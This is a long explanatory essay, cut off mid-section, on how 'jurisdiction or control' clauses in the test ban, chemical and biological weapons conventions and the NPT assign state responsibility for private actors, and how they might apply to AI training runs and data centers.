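# "Jurisdiction or control" clauses in arms-control treaties as a model for binding AI firms

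## What do "territory", "jurisdiction" and "control" mean, and why do treaties use them?

A "jurisdiction or control" clause in a treaty makes a state answer for what happens under its legal authority or within its actual power, including what private people and companies do there. Several arms-control treaties contain one because a treaty binds only the states that join it (its "states parties"), while much of what these treaties restrict can happen in a private laboratory or a commercial chemical plant. Drafters of AI treaties have looked to the same kind of clause to cover data centers, the buildings full of specialized chips where companies train and run AI models.

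A treaty binds companies indirectly. Companies do not sign it and, with few exceptions, have no obligations under it. The state party passes a law that binds them, and its regulators and courts enforce that law. If they don't, other states complain to the government rather than to the company. It is therefore crucial to establish which state must pass and enforce the law. For a factory with local owners and managers, the answer is rarely in doubt. But a large training run, the computation that sets an AI model's parameters, can involve a parent company in one country, a subsidiary in a second and chips in a third. Each government can then plausibly argue that another state is responsible.

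### The three words

A state's territory is the land, coastal waters and airspace over which it is sovereign. Territory is the easiest of the three terms to apply, because you can check on a map whether a building is in a state's territory, except where two states dispute a border.

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority to make and enforce rules over a place, a person or an activity. Its most common basis is territory, but a state may also make rules for its nationals abroad, including companies, and for ships that fly its flag on the high seas, which are no state's territory. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) applies territory and nationality to data centers. The state where a data center stands (the host state) has a claim by territory, and the state where its operator (the company that runs it) is headquartered has one by nationality. These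 are often different states, so overlapping jurisdiction is common in the industry. The researchers collected 775 data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated only 18% of the projects but 48% of them by investment value, which the researchers used as a stand-in for computing capacity. Projects with no identifiable operator made up another 36% of the value, so the American share of this sample could well be higher.

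A state's authority to make rules extends further than its authority to enforce them. A government can forbid its own company to serve a certain customer abroad and fine the company at home if it disobeys, but it cannot send inspectors into a building abroad unless the host state agrees.

Control is a state's actual power over a place or an activity, whether or not it has legal authority there. The standard example is South Africa's hold on Namibia after the United Nations had ended its mandate to govern the territory. South Africa no longer had lawful title, but the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, held in 1971 that it was still accountable to other states for how it used its power there, because it physically controlled the territory. Conversely, a government can claim jurisdiction over a data center without controlling it, as Richardson and colleagues point out.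 Whether it can access the data or restrict the use of the chips depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements with other governments.

In a treaty clause, "control" means control by a state. Business lawyers also use the word for corporate control, which is a parent company's power over its subsidiary. If a firm from one country owns every share of a subsidiary in another, the firm has corporate control of the subsidiary, but this ownership does not establish whether the firm's government controls anything.

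### Where the phrase comes from

In arms control the phrase goes back at least to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Its first article, as given in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty*, commits each party "to prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" nuclear explosions "at any place under its jurisdiction or control". "Not to carry out" covers the state's own tests. The state must also "prohibit" other people's explosions by law and "prevent" them by practical action. The wording therefore covers private nuclear explosions, though they were not much of a worry in 1963.

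The treaty does not state why it adds "or control", but the most plausible explanation is the location of earlier test sites. The United States had tested at Bikini and Enewetak in the Marshall Islands, which it governed as a UN trustee without being sovereign there. Britain had tested in the Australian desert, with Australia's consent. A ban limited to each party's territory would not have covered those places. "Jurisdiction" alone would have covered the atolls fairly well, since the trusteeship gave the United States power to legislate for them, but parties could still have disputed whether it covered a test range on an ally's land or territory under military occupation. Adding "or control" avoids that dispute by making whichever state runs a place responsible for it. This is an inference from the effect of the words, and the negotiators may have had other reasons as well.

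Underground tests remained lawful, but according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space and Under Water*, they must not send radioactive debris beyond the territorial limits of "the State under whose jurisdiction or control" they take place. Territory here sets the boundary the debris may not cross, while jurisdiction or control identifies the state that must contain it. The singular "the State" implies that one government is answerable for each explosion, and the clause has no rule for cases where two are. That was a safe assumption when only a handful of governments had nuclear weapons.

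The treaty also requires each party to refrain from causing, encouraging or in any way taking part in a forbidden explosion anywhere. Unlike the first obligation, this one applies wherever the state acts. Later treaties developed it into what is best called an assistance ban.

As the phrase spread beyond nuclear tests, its wording changed. The 1963 clause applies to a *place* under a state's jurisdiction or control. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea uses the phrase for *activities*, requiring states to ensure that activities under their jurisdiction or control do not cause pollution damage to other states. The chemical and biological weapons conventions have their own variants. The difference matters for AI because a data center is a place and a training run is an activity. Staff in one country can start, watch and stop a run on machines in another, so the run may be under the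 first country's control if the clause covers activities, but not if it covers only places.

Lawyers have argued for decades about what "control" covers. The International Law Commission is a UN body of legal experts that writes down and develops the general rules of international law. In a debate in the late 1980s, one member proposed tying control to land, so that a state's duty would cover activities "in territory under its effective control". The Commission's *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, finished in 2001, did not adopt that limit. They define the "State of origin" of a risk as the one in whose territory, "or otherwise under the jurisdiction or control of which", an activity takes place. Usage is still unsettled. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* quotes the International Court of Justice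 in 2025 on activities within states' "jurisdiction or effective control". If "effective" is given weight, it sets a stricter test than "control" alone.

### When two states have jurisdiction over one activity

The International Law Commission's articles on *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* come closest to a general answer on which state must take precautions when two have a claim to jurisdiction. They oblige the state of origin to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm across borders, or at least to reduce the risk as far as possible. According to the official commentary on the first article, an activity's location on a state's territory is conclusive evidence of that state's jurisdiction, and the territorial claim prevails over competing claims. The exception is when international law requires the territorial state to give way. The usual example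 is a foreign ship in innocent passage through coastal waters, for which the flag state must take the precautions.

The commentary then adds that where several states have jurisdiction concurrently, each of them must comply individually and, when appropriate, jointly.

These two statements are hard to reconcile. Saying that the territorial claim "prevails" could suggest that the other state has no obligation, whereas "individually and jointly" places the obligation on both. The most sensible reading is that a host state cannot excuse itself by pointing to a foreign operator, and that the operator's state must still do whatever it lawfully can from a distance. But the Commission did not state this explicitly, and a government that wanted to do nothing could cite only the first statement.

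The rule has two further limits that matter for AI. The prevention articles never became a treaty, so they bind states only as far as they reflect customary international law. They also cover only activities that international law does not prohibit and that threaten harm through physical consequences, such as operating a dam or a chemical works near a border. A treaty that banned certain training runs would therefore take those runs outside the articles. The Commission's answer is a useful model for drafting an AI treaty, but it would not by itself fill the gap if the drafters failed to address the problem.

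### A state's own acts, and its failure to stop other people's

A state can be at fault for something a company does in two ways. The company's conduct may legally count as the state's own, which lawyers call attribution. Or the conduct may remain private, and the state is at fault for failing to prevent it.

The International Law Commission's *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) set out the rules for attributing conduct to a state. A state is always responsible for the conduct of its organs, such as its army and its ministries. Article 5 extends this to a body that is not an organ but has power under national law to exercise some governmental authority, as long as it is acting in that capacity at the time. A typical example is a private firm that guards prisoners under a public contract. Article 8 covers people who in fact act on a state's instructions,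 or under its direction or control. "Control" is narrower here than in a "jurisdiction or control" clause, because it concerns the state's control over particular conduct. Since 1986, the International Court of Justice has required effective control of the specific operation.

That test is hard to meet for companies. In its commentary on article 8, the International Law Commission considers that a company's conduct is not attributable to a state merely because the state set up or owns the company. An AI developer with a government shareholder or a large defense contract remains a private actor for most of what it does. A specific training run could be attributed to the state if a ministry commissioned it and directed how the company carried it out.

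For most of what AI companies do, the state will therefore have only a duty of prevention. *The State's Duty to Protect in the Absence of Effective Government* describes the state in such cases as responsible for its own failure to prevent or redress the conduct, not for the conduct itself. The study presents sovereignty as the source of a general duty to keep order on the state's territory. This is another reason territory matters so much in this branch of law, because a state that claims supreme authority over land can hardly disclaim what happens there.

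The International Court of Justice gave a clear recent statement of the point in July 2025, in an advisory opinion on states' obligations over climate change. Some participants had argued that greenhouse gas emissions come from private actors and that nobody can attribute them to a state. The Court replied that the question does not arise. States have a duty to regulate private actors, and what one attributes to the state is its own act or omission, namely the failure to regulate them with due diligence. The Court also named things that governments do with their own hands, such as granting exploration licences and subsidizing fossil fuels, as possible parts of a wrongful failure to protect the climate. (It is not a long step from there to a permit for a data center.)

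Due diligence is a duty to make reasonable efforts. On the Court's account, a state incurs responsibility if it failed to take all the measures within its power to prevent the harm, not simply because the harm happened. Whether it failed depends on the facts of the case. In discussing pollution of the sea, the Court described the required diligence as stringent and endorsed an earlier formula under which it must be "more severe for the riskier activities". It listed legislation, administrative procedures and enforcement among the measures a state may have to adopt. It wanted their adequacy judged by objective criteria, including the best available science and the means of the state concerned, so a rich state with a competent regulator has to do more than a poor state without one.

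The advisory opinion is not binding, and it concerns the climate. But its reasoning on private actors relies on two earlier judgments that did bind the states involved, on the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran (1980) and on pulp mills on the river between Argentina and Uruguay (2010). The word "prevent" in a treaty does not necessarily promise more than effort. In 2007 the Court read the duty to prevent genocide as a duty to do what a state reasonably can. Drafters who want a guarantee of results have to write one. The argument for doing so with AI is that if a dangerous model gets out, it will matter little to other states that the host government tried hard to prevent it. The argument against is that governments rarely sign guarantees about the behavior of private companies, and those that do sign have a reason to avoid finding out what the companies are doing.

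In the same opinion, the Court took the view that the ordinary rules of responsibility can handle cases with several wrongdoing states, and that an injured state can invoke the responsibility of one without pursuing the others. In an AI case, a host state's negligence would therefore not excuse negligence by the operator's government. That does not settle how much diligence each state owed.

### Which state a company belongs to

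Jurisdiction by nationality can cover companies only if companies have a nationality. The leading case on this is *Barcelona Traction*, which the International Court of Justice (1970) decided between Belgium and Spain. The Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company was a holding company incorporated in Toronto in 1911 to build an electricity system in Catalonia. It operated through subsidiaries, some of which it owned entirely or almost entirely. Three of these were Canadian companies, and others were formed under Spanish law. A Spanish court declared the parent bankrupt in 1948. Belgium sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders, who it said held about 88% of the parent's shares.

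Belgium lost because the company was Canadian. A state has the right to bring claims on behalf of its nationals, which is called diplomatic protection. For this purpose, a company is a national of the state under whose law it is incorporated and in whose territory it has its registered office. The Court acknowledged that some governments also require, for instance, a center of management in the country or a substantial local shareholding before they will protect a company. But it found that no absolute test of a "genuine connection" had won general acceptance. Barcelona Traction had in any case kept its registered office, accounts and share registers in Canada for over fifty years.

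This rested on a firm view that a company and its shareholders are separate legal persons with separate rights for as long as the company exists, even if it is only a means to the shareholders' ends. A parent company is legally a shareholder, so its subsidiary has the nationality of the state where the subsidiary was incorporated, not the parent's nationality, however tightly the parent controls it.

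National courts sometimes "lift the corporate veil", looking through the company to the people behind it, in cases of fraud or to stop "the evasion of legal requirements or of obligations". The Court accepted that international law may do the same in special circumstances. A subsidiary that existed only to put a training run out of reach of a treaty would be an obvious candidate. But the Court treated lifting the veil as exceptional, and did not lift it for the Belgians.

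The Court's fifty-year-old decision about shares in an electricity company applies only partly to a duty to regulate AI companies, because it settled which government may bring a claim for a company and did not address which government must restrain one. One of the Court's main reasons was that shares are widely scattered and change hands often, so a right of protection for every shareholder's government would produce competing claims and general insecurity. That reasoning is much weaker for a duty, since overlapping supervision means more paperwork for the company, while a gap leaves it unsupervised. The Court also noted that states can and do agree on different rules by treaty, and some treaties do classify companies by who owns them. Where the treaty is silent, incorporation and registered office remain the starting point.

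### A training run with links to three states

Suppose a parent company is incorporated and has its seat in home state A. It owns a subsidiary incorporated in state B. The subsidiary trains a large AI model in a data center in host state D. A different company, the operator, runs the data center and is also from state A.

The run takes 5 × 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that make up the training of a model. The subsidiary rents 10,000 H100 chips, a type of AI processor made by Nvidia. Each can perform at most about 990 TFLOP per second, or 990 trillion operations, and in practice the run uses half of that capacity. The duration follows:

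10,000 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.5 = 4.95 × 10^18 FLOP per second

5 × 10^24 ÷ 4.95 × 10^18 ≈ 1.01 million seconds, or about 12 days

State D has the territory. State B has jurisdiction by nationality over the subsidiary, which is doing the training, though there may be no chips or engineers in State B. State A has jurisdiction by nationality over the parent and the operator. Under the rule in *Barcelona Traction*, it does not have jurisdiction by nationality over the subsidiary, even though the subsidiary does what the parent tells it. Whether any of the three states has control, meaning actual power to stop the run, depends on facts beyond location and nationality, such as who can cut the electricity and who can revoke the subsidiary's access to the chips.

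The twelve-day run would take only three days with four times as many chips at the same utilization. A government that first hears of such a run after it has begun has very little time to act, so due diligence here would have to consist mostly of measures already in place, such as a licence or a duty to report large runs in advance.

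## How do the chemical and biological weapons conventions divide duties between states?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 each ban a whole class of weapons, and much of the equipment that could make those weapons belongs to private companies. A pesticide factory has much of what is needed to make nerve gas, and a vaccine plant could grow anthrax. The BWC covers private conduct in one sentence, while the CWC covers it in three articles that set different duties for different places and people. The CWC is easier to start with because its drafters left a record of some of their choices.

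### The state's own acts

States negotiated the CWC in the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva. Its *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992) already has the final treaty's wording in the clauses relevant here. Under Article I, a state party must never "under any circumstances" develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, or make military preparations to use them. These bans have no geographical limit, so a government that made nerve gas in a rented laboratory abroad would break them just as if it had made the gas at home. But they cover only the state's own conduct, so a company's work counts only when the rules of attribution treat it as the state's.

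The same list contains the assistance ban, which forbids a state to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty prohibits a state party from doing. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* takes "anyone" to include corporations and individuals as well as other states, so a government cannot get around the treaty by working through somebody else.

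A state must destroy the chemical weapons and production facilities it "owns or possesses", and also any that are "located in any place under its jurisdiction or control", whoever owns them. If a private group hides sarin in a rented warehouse, the state on whose territory the warehouse stands must destroy the sarin.

Article I also binds two states at once when one has abandoned weapons on the other's territory without its consent. On the American reading, each state has a separate and full duty to destroy the weapons, and neither can use the other's inaction as an excuse. The detailed rules require the state that left the weapons to provide money and technical help, and the other state to cooperate. These rules are much clearer than the International Law Commission's general answer for states with concurrent jurisdiction, partly because they cover one narrow situation.

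### Why the wording attaches to places

The BWC requires a state to destroy the banned agents and weapons that are in its possession or under its jurisdiction or control. "Control" there applies to an object, such as a flask of anthrax. The CWC's negotiators started from the same idea but later applied jurisdiction or control to places instead. The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1991) contains the "rolling text", the running draft in which square brackets marked words that delegations had not yet agreed. In that draft, the paragraph on destroying weapons still covered weapons under a state's "jurisdiction or control", with the words "jurisdiction or" in brackets. A footnote marked this paragraph as needing further discussion. The next paragraph, on production facilities, already covered facilities in *places* under a state's jurisdiction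 or control. A year later, both paragraphs used the formula based on places.

The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains that the drafters applied "jurisdiction or control" to places and "owns or possesses" to things to avoid disputes over what it means to control a thing. International law has a fairly settled idea of what it means for a state to have jurisdiction or control over a place, but not over a thing. During the talks, the delegations could not agree whether a state "controls" a chemical agent when it owns part of the company that developed the agent but the company is located in another state party.

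According to one government that took part in the talks, the negotiators faced the problem of corporate control in the case of companies that a state partly owned. They could not solve it, so they worded the text to avoid it. If they could not agree on how to treat such a company, they would hardly have agreed on one whose only link to the state was a parent company there.

The American analysis defines a place under a state's jurisdiction or control as one where the state exercises "legal or physical control of activities occurring in that place". Its examples of jurisdiction are the state's territory, ships and aircraft registered under the state's flag and, in certain cases, the territory of another state. Its examples of control are military and government facilities abroad and occupied territory. Neither list includes a commercial factory abroad whose parent company is based in the state.

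### The duty to watch over industry

Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives states the right to develop, produce, trade and use toxic chemicals for purposes the treaty does not prohibit, including industry, farming, research and medicine. Paragraph 2 then requires each state to adopt "the necessary measures to ensure" that toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) serve only such purposes on its territory and in any other place under its jurisdiction or control.

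This duty covers a very broad range of chemicals. Sims (2003), in *The Importance of National Implementing Legislation for the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that it rests on the "general purpose criterion", under which a chemical's coverage depends on what somebody intends to do with it, whether or not it appears on any list. The treaty therefore covers poisons invented after states signed it, and governments have to watch for the misuse of unlisted chemicals too.

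The lists, called schedules, determine how closely international inspectors look. For Schedule 1 chemicals, the state must accept systematic inspection and monitoring with on-site instruments. For Schedules 2 and 3, it must accept data reporting and on-site checks, and for certain other chemical plants, data reporting and eventually inspection. The state must submit its first declaration within 30 days of joining and further ones every year. The company that owns the plant must provide the information and let inspectors in, but only because national law requires it to.

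Article VI divides the work between states by location. If a German company owns a chemical plant in Brazil, Brazil must declare the plant and let the inspectors in, and Article VI gives Germany no duty regarding it. The attraction of this rule is that the inspectors nearly always know which government to ask. A similar clause in an AI treaty would make each host state answer for the data centers on its soil, whoever owned them. (Facilities that one state operates on another's territory, such as a military base, need separate rules.)

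### Three duties of different strength

Article VII tells states what to do about private conduct in general, including conduct that has nothing to do with the chemical industry. Its first paragraph requires each state to adopt the measures it needs to carry out the treaty, "in accordance with its constitutional processes", and then lists three particular duties:

- The state must "prohibit natural and legal persons" from doing what the treaty bans, both on its own territory and in other places where international law recognizes its jurisdiction. It must enact criminal law for this purpose.
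- It must "not permit" such activities in any place under its control.
- It must extend that criminal law to the same activities "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality", again in conformity with international law.

The first duty is the strongest, because it covers everyone in the place, whatever their nationality, and requires punishment. "Natural persons" are human beings, and "legal persons" are companies and other bodies with legal rights and duties of their own. Gestri (1991), in *Jurisdiction over Private Extra-Territorial Activities under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, read the draft of this clause as covering the state's land, its coastal waters and the private ships and aircraft flying its flag. He also found a weak spot in the clause, because the right of innocent passage makes it uncertain whether the coastal state could stop a foreign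 merchant ship carrying chemicals to a weapons factory in a third country.

The second duty applies where a state has power but may lack lawful authority. The treaty doesn't define what counts as a place under a state's control. Gestri had in mind military occupation and bases abroad, and noted that the 1963 test ban uses similar wording. The duty does not require criminal law. Judging from the wording, this is probably because an occupying army or the tenant of a foreign base often has no right to legislate for everyone there, although it can physically stop them.

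How much effort "not permit" demands is debatable. Sims considers it as strict as the BWC's "prevent" and says it requires states to be "active, not passive". One objection is that the drafters knew the BWC's wording and chose a different verb. A government unaware of a laboratory on its base can say it did not permit the laboratory, but would find it harder to say it had tried to prevent it. In practice the difference may be small, since even "prevent" usually demands only reasonable effort. A government that could easily have found out and chose not to would struggle to defend itself under either verb. On its own territory, a state usually has both jurisdiction and control, so both duties apply there along with the duty under Article VI.

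Only the third duty covers what a state's citizens do abroad. A state must be able to prosecute them for making mustard gas in another country, even one that never joined the treaty. It cannot arrest them there, so it depends on the legal assistance that the treaty requires states parties to give one another.

A duty to pass a law has the practical advantage that others can check whether a state has done so. States must report their laws and other measures to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty. Early results were poor. By February 2003, almost six years after the treaty entered into force, 82 states parties (55%) had reported, according to Sims, and only 42 had legislation covering all the key areas. In an earlier OPCW survey, 11 of the 86 governments that replied admitted that they had no legislation to enforce Article I. The OPCW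 could tell from these replies, without inspecting any factories, that the 11 states were in breach, whether or not anyone on their territory was making chemical weapons.

### Why companies abroad fall outside

The third duty covers only human beings. The limit is deliberate, because the first duty, two clauses earlier in the same paragraph, expressly includes legal persons. A state must therefore have a criminal law that covers its citizens if they make chemical weapons abroad, but the treaty does not require that law to cover its companies if they do the same.

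The difference came in with the 1991 version of the rolling text. Gestri found no rule on nationals abroad in the 1990 version. The delegations discussed the subject in consultations, and a working paper on "Jurisdiction and control" recorded the outcome. They generally accepted that a state should have jurisdiction over every person and company on its territory, but disagreed about how far they were "able and/or willing" to apply criminal law to their nationals abroad. The paper specified that nationals meant both natural persons and legal entities. The 1991 version then added a duty for natural persons.

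The negotiators had therefore considered companies, and the compromise left them out. Between August 1991 and August 1992 they reworked this paragraph, adding the requirement of criminal law to the first duty and tying the third duty to that requirement, but they kept the phrase "natural persons".

Gestri reports no reason from the delegations for the omission, and no statement from them on multinational companies as such. He wrote in November 1991, nine months before the text was complete, so somebody may have explained it later. His own explanation is political. Governments that disagree about laws that apply abroad are normally arguing over whether a state *may* regulate conduct in another country, but the CWC's drafters were deciding whether a state *must* do so. Governments that had spent decades denying that other states had this right would have had to accept that states were obliged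 to regulate abroad.

In 1982 the United States tried to block a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe by forbidding the foreign subsidiaries of American companies to supply equipment for it. Britain and France passed laws prohibiting companies in their countries, including subsidiaries with American parents, from obeying. The European Community protested that the subsidiaries were not American, citing the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Barcelona Traction*. A Dutch court ordered one subsidiary to deliver its equipment, holding that the company was Dutch because it was organized under Dutch law and had its registered office and real center of administration in the Netherlands. Some companies that did deliver lost the right to receive American exports. Gestri found it hard to imagine that states that had so recently opposed this use of American power would write a similar power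 into the CWC. The American government also seemed to have grown cautious. In a Senate hearing in 1989, a senior State Department official appeared to rule out applying American sanctions law abroad to firms that helped other countries obtain chemical weapons.

This is a good explanation for the missing duty on subsidiaries, but it works less well for branches. A branch is part of the company that opened it and has no separate legal existence, so the company's home state can regulate it on the ordinary basis of nationality. Gestri proposed requiring each state to prohibit every company incorporated under its laws from engaging in banned activities anywhere, and he expected no special objections. The final text does not contain such a rule.

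A second reason may lie in the word "able". The third duty is about criminal law, and in several European legal systems of the time a company could not commit a crime. France introduced criminal liability for companies only in 1994, and Germany still relies on administrative fines. These governments could ban companies from making chemical weapons at home and enforce the ban by other means, but to extend their *criminal* law to companies abroad, they would first have had to change a basic rule of their legal systems. No direct evidence shows that this decided the matter, but it would explain why branches were omitted, which the political explanation does not.

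The omission mattered in practice in 1991. Gestri mentions reports that companies in developing countries, particularly India, had sold large quantities of chemical weapons material to Iraq and other Middle Eastern states, and that Western nationals controlled these companies. The gap is dangerous only where the host state fails to act. If the host state is a party, its own first duty covers every company on its territory, including foreign ones, so the gap has shrunk as membership has grown. The *Commentary to the Draft Convention*, which the Harvard Sussex Program on chemical and biological weapons prepared for a proposed criminal law treaty, counted 183 states parties to the CWC in February 2008 and only 12 states outside.

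An AI treaty would probably begin with far fewer members. A company would have many host countries outside the treaty to choose from, so the same omission would do much more damage.

### How far the assistance ban narrows the gap

The gap is narrower than the third duty alone suggests, because the first duty covers "any activity prohibited to a State Party", which includes assisting others. Read together, Articles I and VII require a state to prohibit everyone on its territory, including companies, from assisting, encouraging or inducing anyone, anywhere in the world, to make chemical weapons.

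Suppose a parent company in state A has a subsidiary in state B, which has not joined the treaty, and the subsidiary starts to make nerve gas. If the parent ships ingredients from A, sends designs or money from its headquarters, or tells the subsidiary to go ahead, it is acting on A's territory, and A must have a criminal law against that. The third duty covers any citizens of A who work at the plant in B. The duties do not cover the conduct of the subsidiary itself, or of its foreign staff, when it gets no help or encouragement from A. A parent that only holds the shares and collects the dividends is a doubtful case, because "assist" normally implies doing something.

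This reading depends on parliaments copying the assistance ban into national law. Sims stresses that national prohibitions must be "co-extensive" with the treaty's. A country that outlawed only making, holding and using chemical weapons would leave the parent company free to help.

The ban also applies directly to governments. State A would break it by giving the subsidiary an export credit for the nerve gas plant. Failing to stop the subsidiary would probably not break it, because the three verbs all describe active conduct. The assistance ban therefore does not replace a duty to supervise companies abroad.

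Prosecutors can sometimes reach the same business by charging the individual behind it. The *Commentary to the Draft Convention* cites Frans van Anraat, a Dutchman who knowingly supplied Iraq with chemicals for its weapons during the war with Iran in the 1980s. Dutch prosecutors later secured his conviction for complicity in war crimes. The case rested on the law of war rather than on the CWC, and it required proof that somebody had used the weapons, which a conviction under a CWC-style law would not require.

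### The older treaty: one sentence for everything

The BWC, as reproduced in the National Academies Press' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling*, has no equivalent of the CWC's three separate duties. Article IV requires each state to do what is needed to "prohibit and prevent" the development, production, acquisition and retention of biological weapons "within the territory of such State, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere". Both verbs apply to all three situations. On a foreign base, a BWC party must therefore prohibit as well as prevent banned activities, while a CWC party need only "not permit" them.

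Article IV mentions neither nationals nor companies, so it can be read broadly or narrowly. On the broad reading, "under its jurisdiction" describes the activity rather than a place, and a state has jurisdiction over its nationals wherever they are. Article IV would then cover a company incorporated in the state that grew anthrax abroad, because the state has the legal authority to forbid it. The word "anywhere" slightly favors this reading, although grammatically it may modify only "control".

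On the narrow reading, Article IV covers territory and territory-like places, but not nationals elsewhere. The states parties seem to have leaned towards this reading. In 1991, the year the draft CWC acquired its clause on nationals, the BWC's third review conference urged them to consider extending their jurisdiction to their nationals wherever an offence took place. The sixth review conference reaffirmed the recommendation in 2006. If governments had believed Article IV already required this, they would have had no reason to ask one another to consider it. The *Commentary to the Draft Convention* likewise describes the recommendation as a way of bringing the BWC into line with the CWC.

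States parties meet at review conferences about every five years to examine how the treaty is working. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the conferences' conclusions can interpret a provision or recommend how to carry it out. A recommendation to consider something does not oblige a state to do it. Some states had already acted; Australia's 1976 biological weapons act, for instance, applies to its citizens abroad. As the *Commentary* reports it, the recommendation refers to "nationals" without the CWC's restriction to natural persons, so a government could apply it to companies.

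The BWC's ban on assistance, in Article III, is narrower than the CWC's. Article III prohibits a state from transferring biological agents, weapons or equipment to "any recipient whatsoever", which includes companies. But its ban on assisting, encouraging or inducing covers only "any State, group of States or international organizations", which leaves out companies and individuals. Suppose a government gives a private laboratory money and advice for making a weapon, but no materials. If the laboratory is in that government's country, the government breaks Article IV by failing to prevent the work. If the laboratory is abroad, the text of Article III does not clearly prohibit the help. UNODA's summary of the article uses "anyone" in describing the assistance ban, but that is the CWC's wording.

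Article IV does not require criminal law either. A state could try to meet its duty to "prohibit and prevent" with licensing rules, laboratory inspections or administrative bans, as long as these were sufficient. The duty is demanding, but other states have little means of checking whether a government is meeting it. The BWC has no formal verification system, only confidence-building measures that encourage states to share information, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

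Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) also requires all states to adopt and enforce effective laws against the manufacture, acquisition and transfer of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by non-state actors, and against assisting or financing such activities. It binds even states that never joined either convention. But according to the *Commentary to the Draft Convention*, it does not require parties to the conventions to do more than the two treaties already require, and it has no rules on which state must take jurisdiction over whom.

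The proposed treaty that the *Commentary* accompanies would go further. It would make biological and chemical weapons offences international crimes and require each state party to be able to try any suspected user of such weapons found on its territory, whatever the suspect's nationality and wherever the attack happened. The Harvard Sussex Program began work on the text in 1996, and the Netherlands presented it to a working group of the European Union's Council in 2002. It remains a proposal, and it covers the criminal liability of individuals.

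### What each convention misses

The table sets out the duties on private conduct. "Sanction" means what the state must do to offenders under its own law.

| Provision | Place | Person | Verb | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWC, Article VI(2) | Territory and other places under jurisdiction or control | Anyone handling toxic chemicals there | "Ensure" | None specified; declarations and inspections for listed chemicals and certain plants |
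| CWC, Article VII(1)(a) | Territory and other places under jurisdiction | People and companies of any nationality | "Prohibit" | Criminal law |
| CWC, Article VII(1)(b) | Places under control | Anyone there | "Not permit" | None specified |
| CWC, Article VII(1)(c) | Anywhere | The state's own nationals, human beings only | "Extend" criminal law | Criminal law |
| BWC, Article IV | Territory, under jurisdiction, or under control anywhere | Not specified | "Prohibit and prevent" | None specified |
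| BWC review conferences, 1991 and 2006 | Anywhere | Nationals | "Consider" | None; a recommendation |

The CWC does not require a home state to act against a company that makes chemical weapons abroad, whether through a branch or a subsidiary, as long as nobody in the home state helps and none of its citizens takes part. The treaty also has a gap for foreign residents. If a chemist who has lived in state A for twenty years on a foreign passport works on a weapon in a country outside the treaty and then returns, the CWC does not require A to have a law under which it could prosecute. The chemist's state of nationality must have such a law if it is a party, but it may never learn of the case. Some states choose to pass laws that cover companies abroad and foreign residents anyway.

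On the narrow reading of Article IV, the BWC does not cover any of these acts, or those of a state's own citizens abroad. On the broad reading, it covers citizens and companies incorporated in the state, which is more than the CWC covers, but not subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. On either reading, a state party need not criminally punish a private offender on its own territory if it can show that other measures were enough to prevent the offence.

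## How do nuclear safeguards decide which state answers for material and research?

The chemical and biological weapons conventions assign most of their duties by place. That suits a factory, but uranium may be mined in one country, enriched (processed to raise the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) in a second, and used as reactor fuel in a third. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use through accounting and inspection, known as safeguards. Safeguards rules specify fairly exactly which state must account for a given kilogram of material, but they are much less exact about which state answers for research that involves no nuclear material.

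### Whom Article III binds

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 divides its parties into five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and non-nuclear-weapon states. Article III(1) requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards on all "source or special fissionable material", which in practice means uranium, plutonium and thorium. The duty covers peaceful nuclear work on the state's territory, under its jurisdiction or "carried out under its control anywhere".

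These are the three links of the Biological Weapons Convention, but here they clearly describe activities. For example, "jurisdiction" extends the duty to the reactor of the *Otto Hahn*, a nuclear-powered merchant ship that sailed under the West German flag from 1968.

Article III(1) does not bind the nuclear-weapon states, but Shaker (1980) points out in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* that Article III(2) restricts them as suppliers. No party may provide nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing or producing it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless safeguards apply to the material. The rule therefore also covers transfers to non-nuclear-weapon states that never joined the treaty. To soften complaints about unequal treatment, the United States and Britain offered in December 1967 to accept safeguards on their own nuclear activities, except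 those relevant to national security.

Rockwood (2013), in *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards*, explains that joining the IAEA does not oblige a state to accept safeguards, and that the agency can apply them in states that are not members. The agency needs the state's consent, normally given through a safeguards agreement. The NPT makes giving that consent a duty. Even a party with no nuclear material must conclude an agreement, according to Shaker, although a protocol can suspend most of it until the state acquires more than a small amount. The agreement therefore establishes which state is responsible for the material before the state has any.

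### From "by it" to "under its control"

Negotiators added the words "under its control" late, and the records show what some of them meant by the phrase. The main dispute over Article III concerned Euratom, the nuclear agency of the six Common Market countries (France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg). Euratom already had its own inspectors, but the Soviet Union insisted on IAEA inspection.

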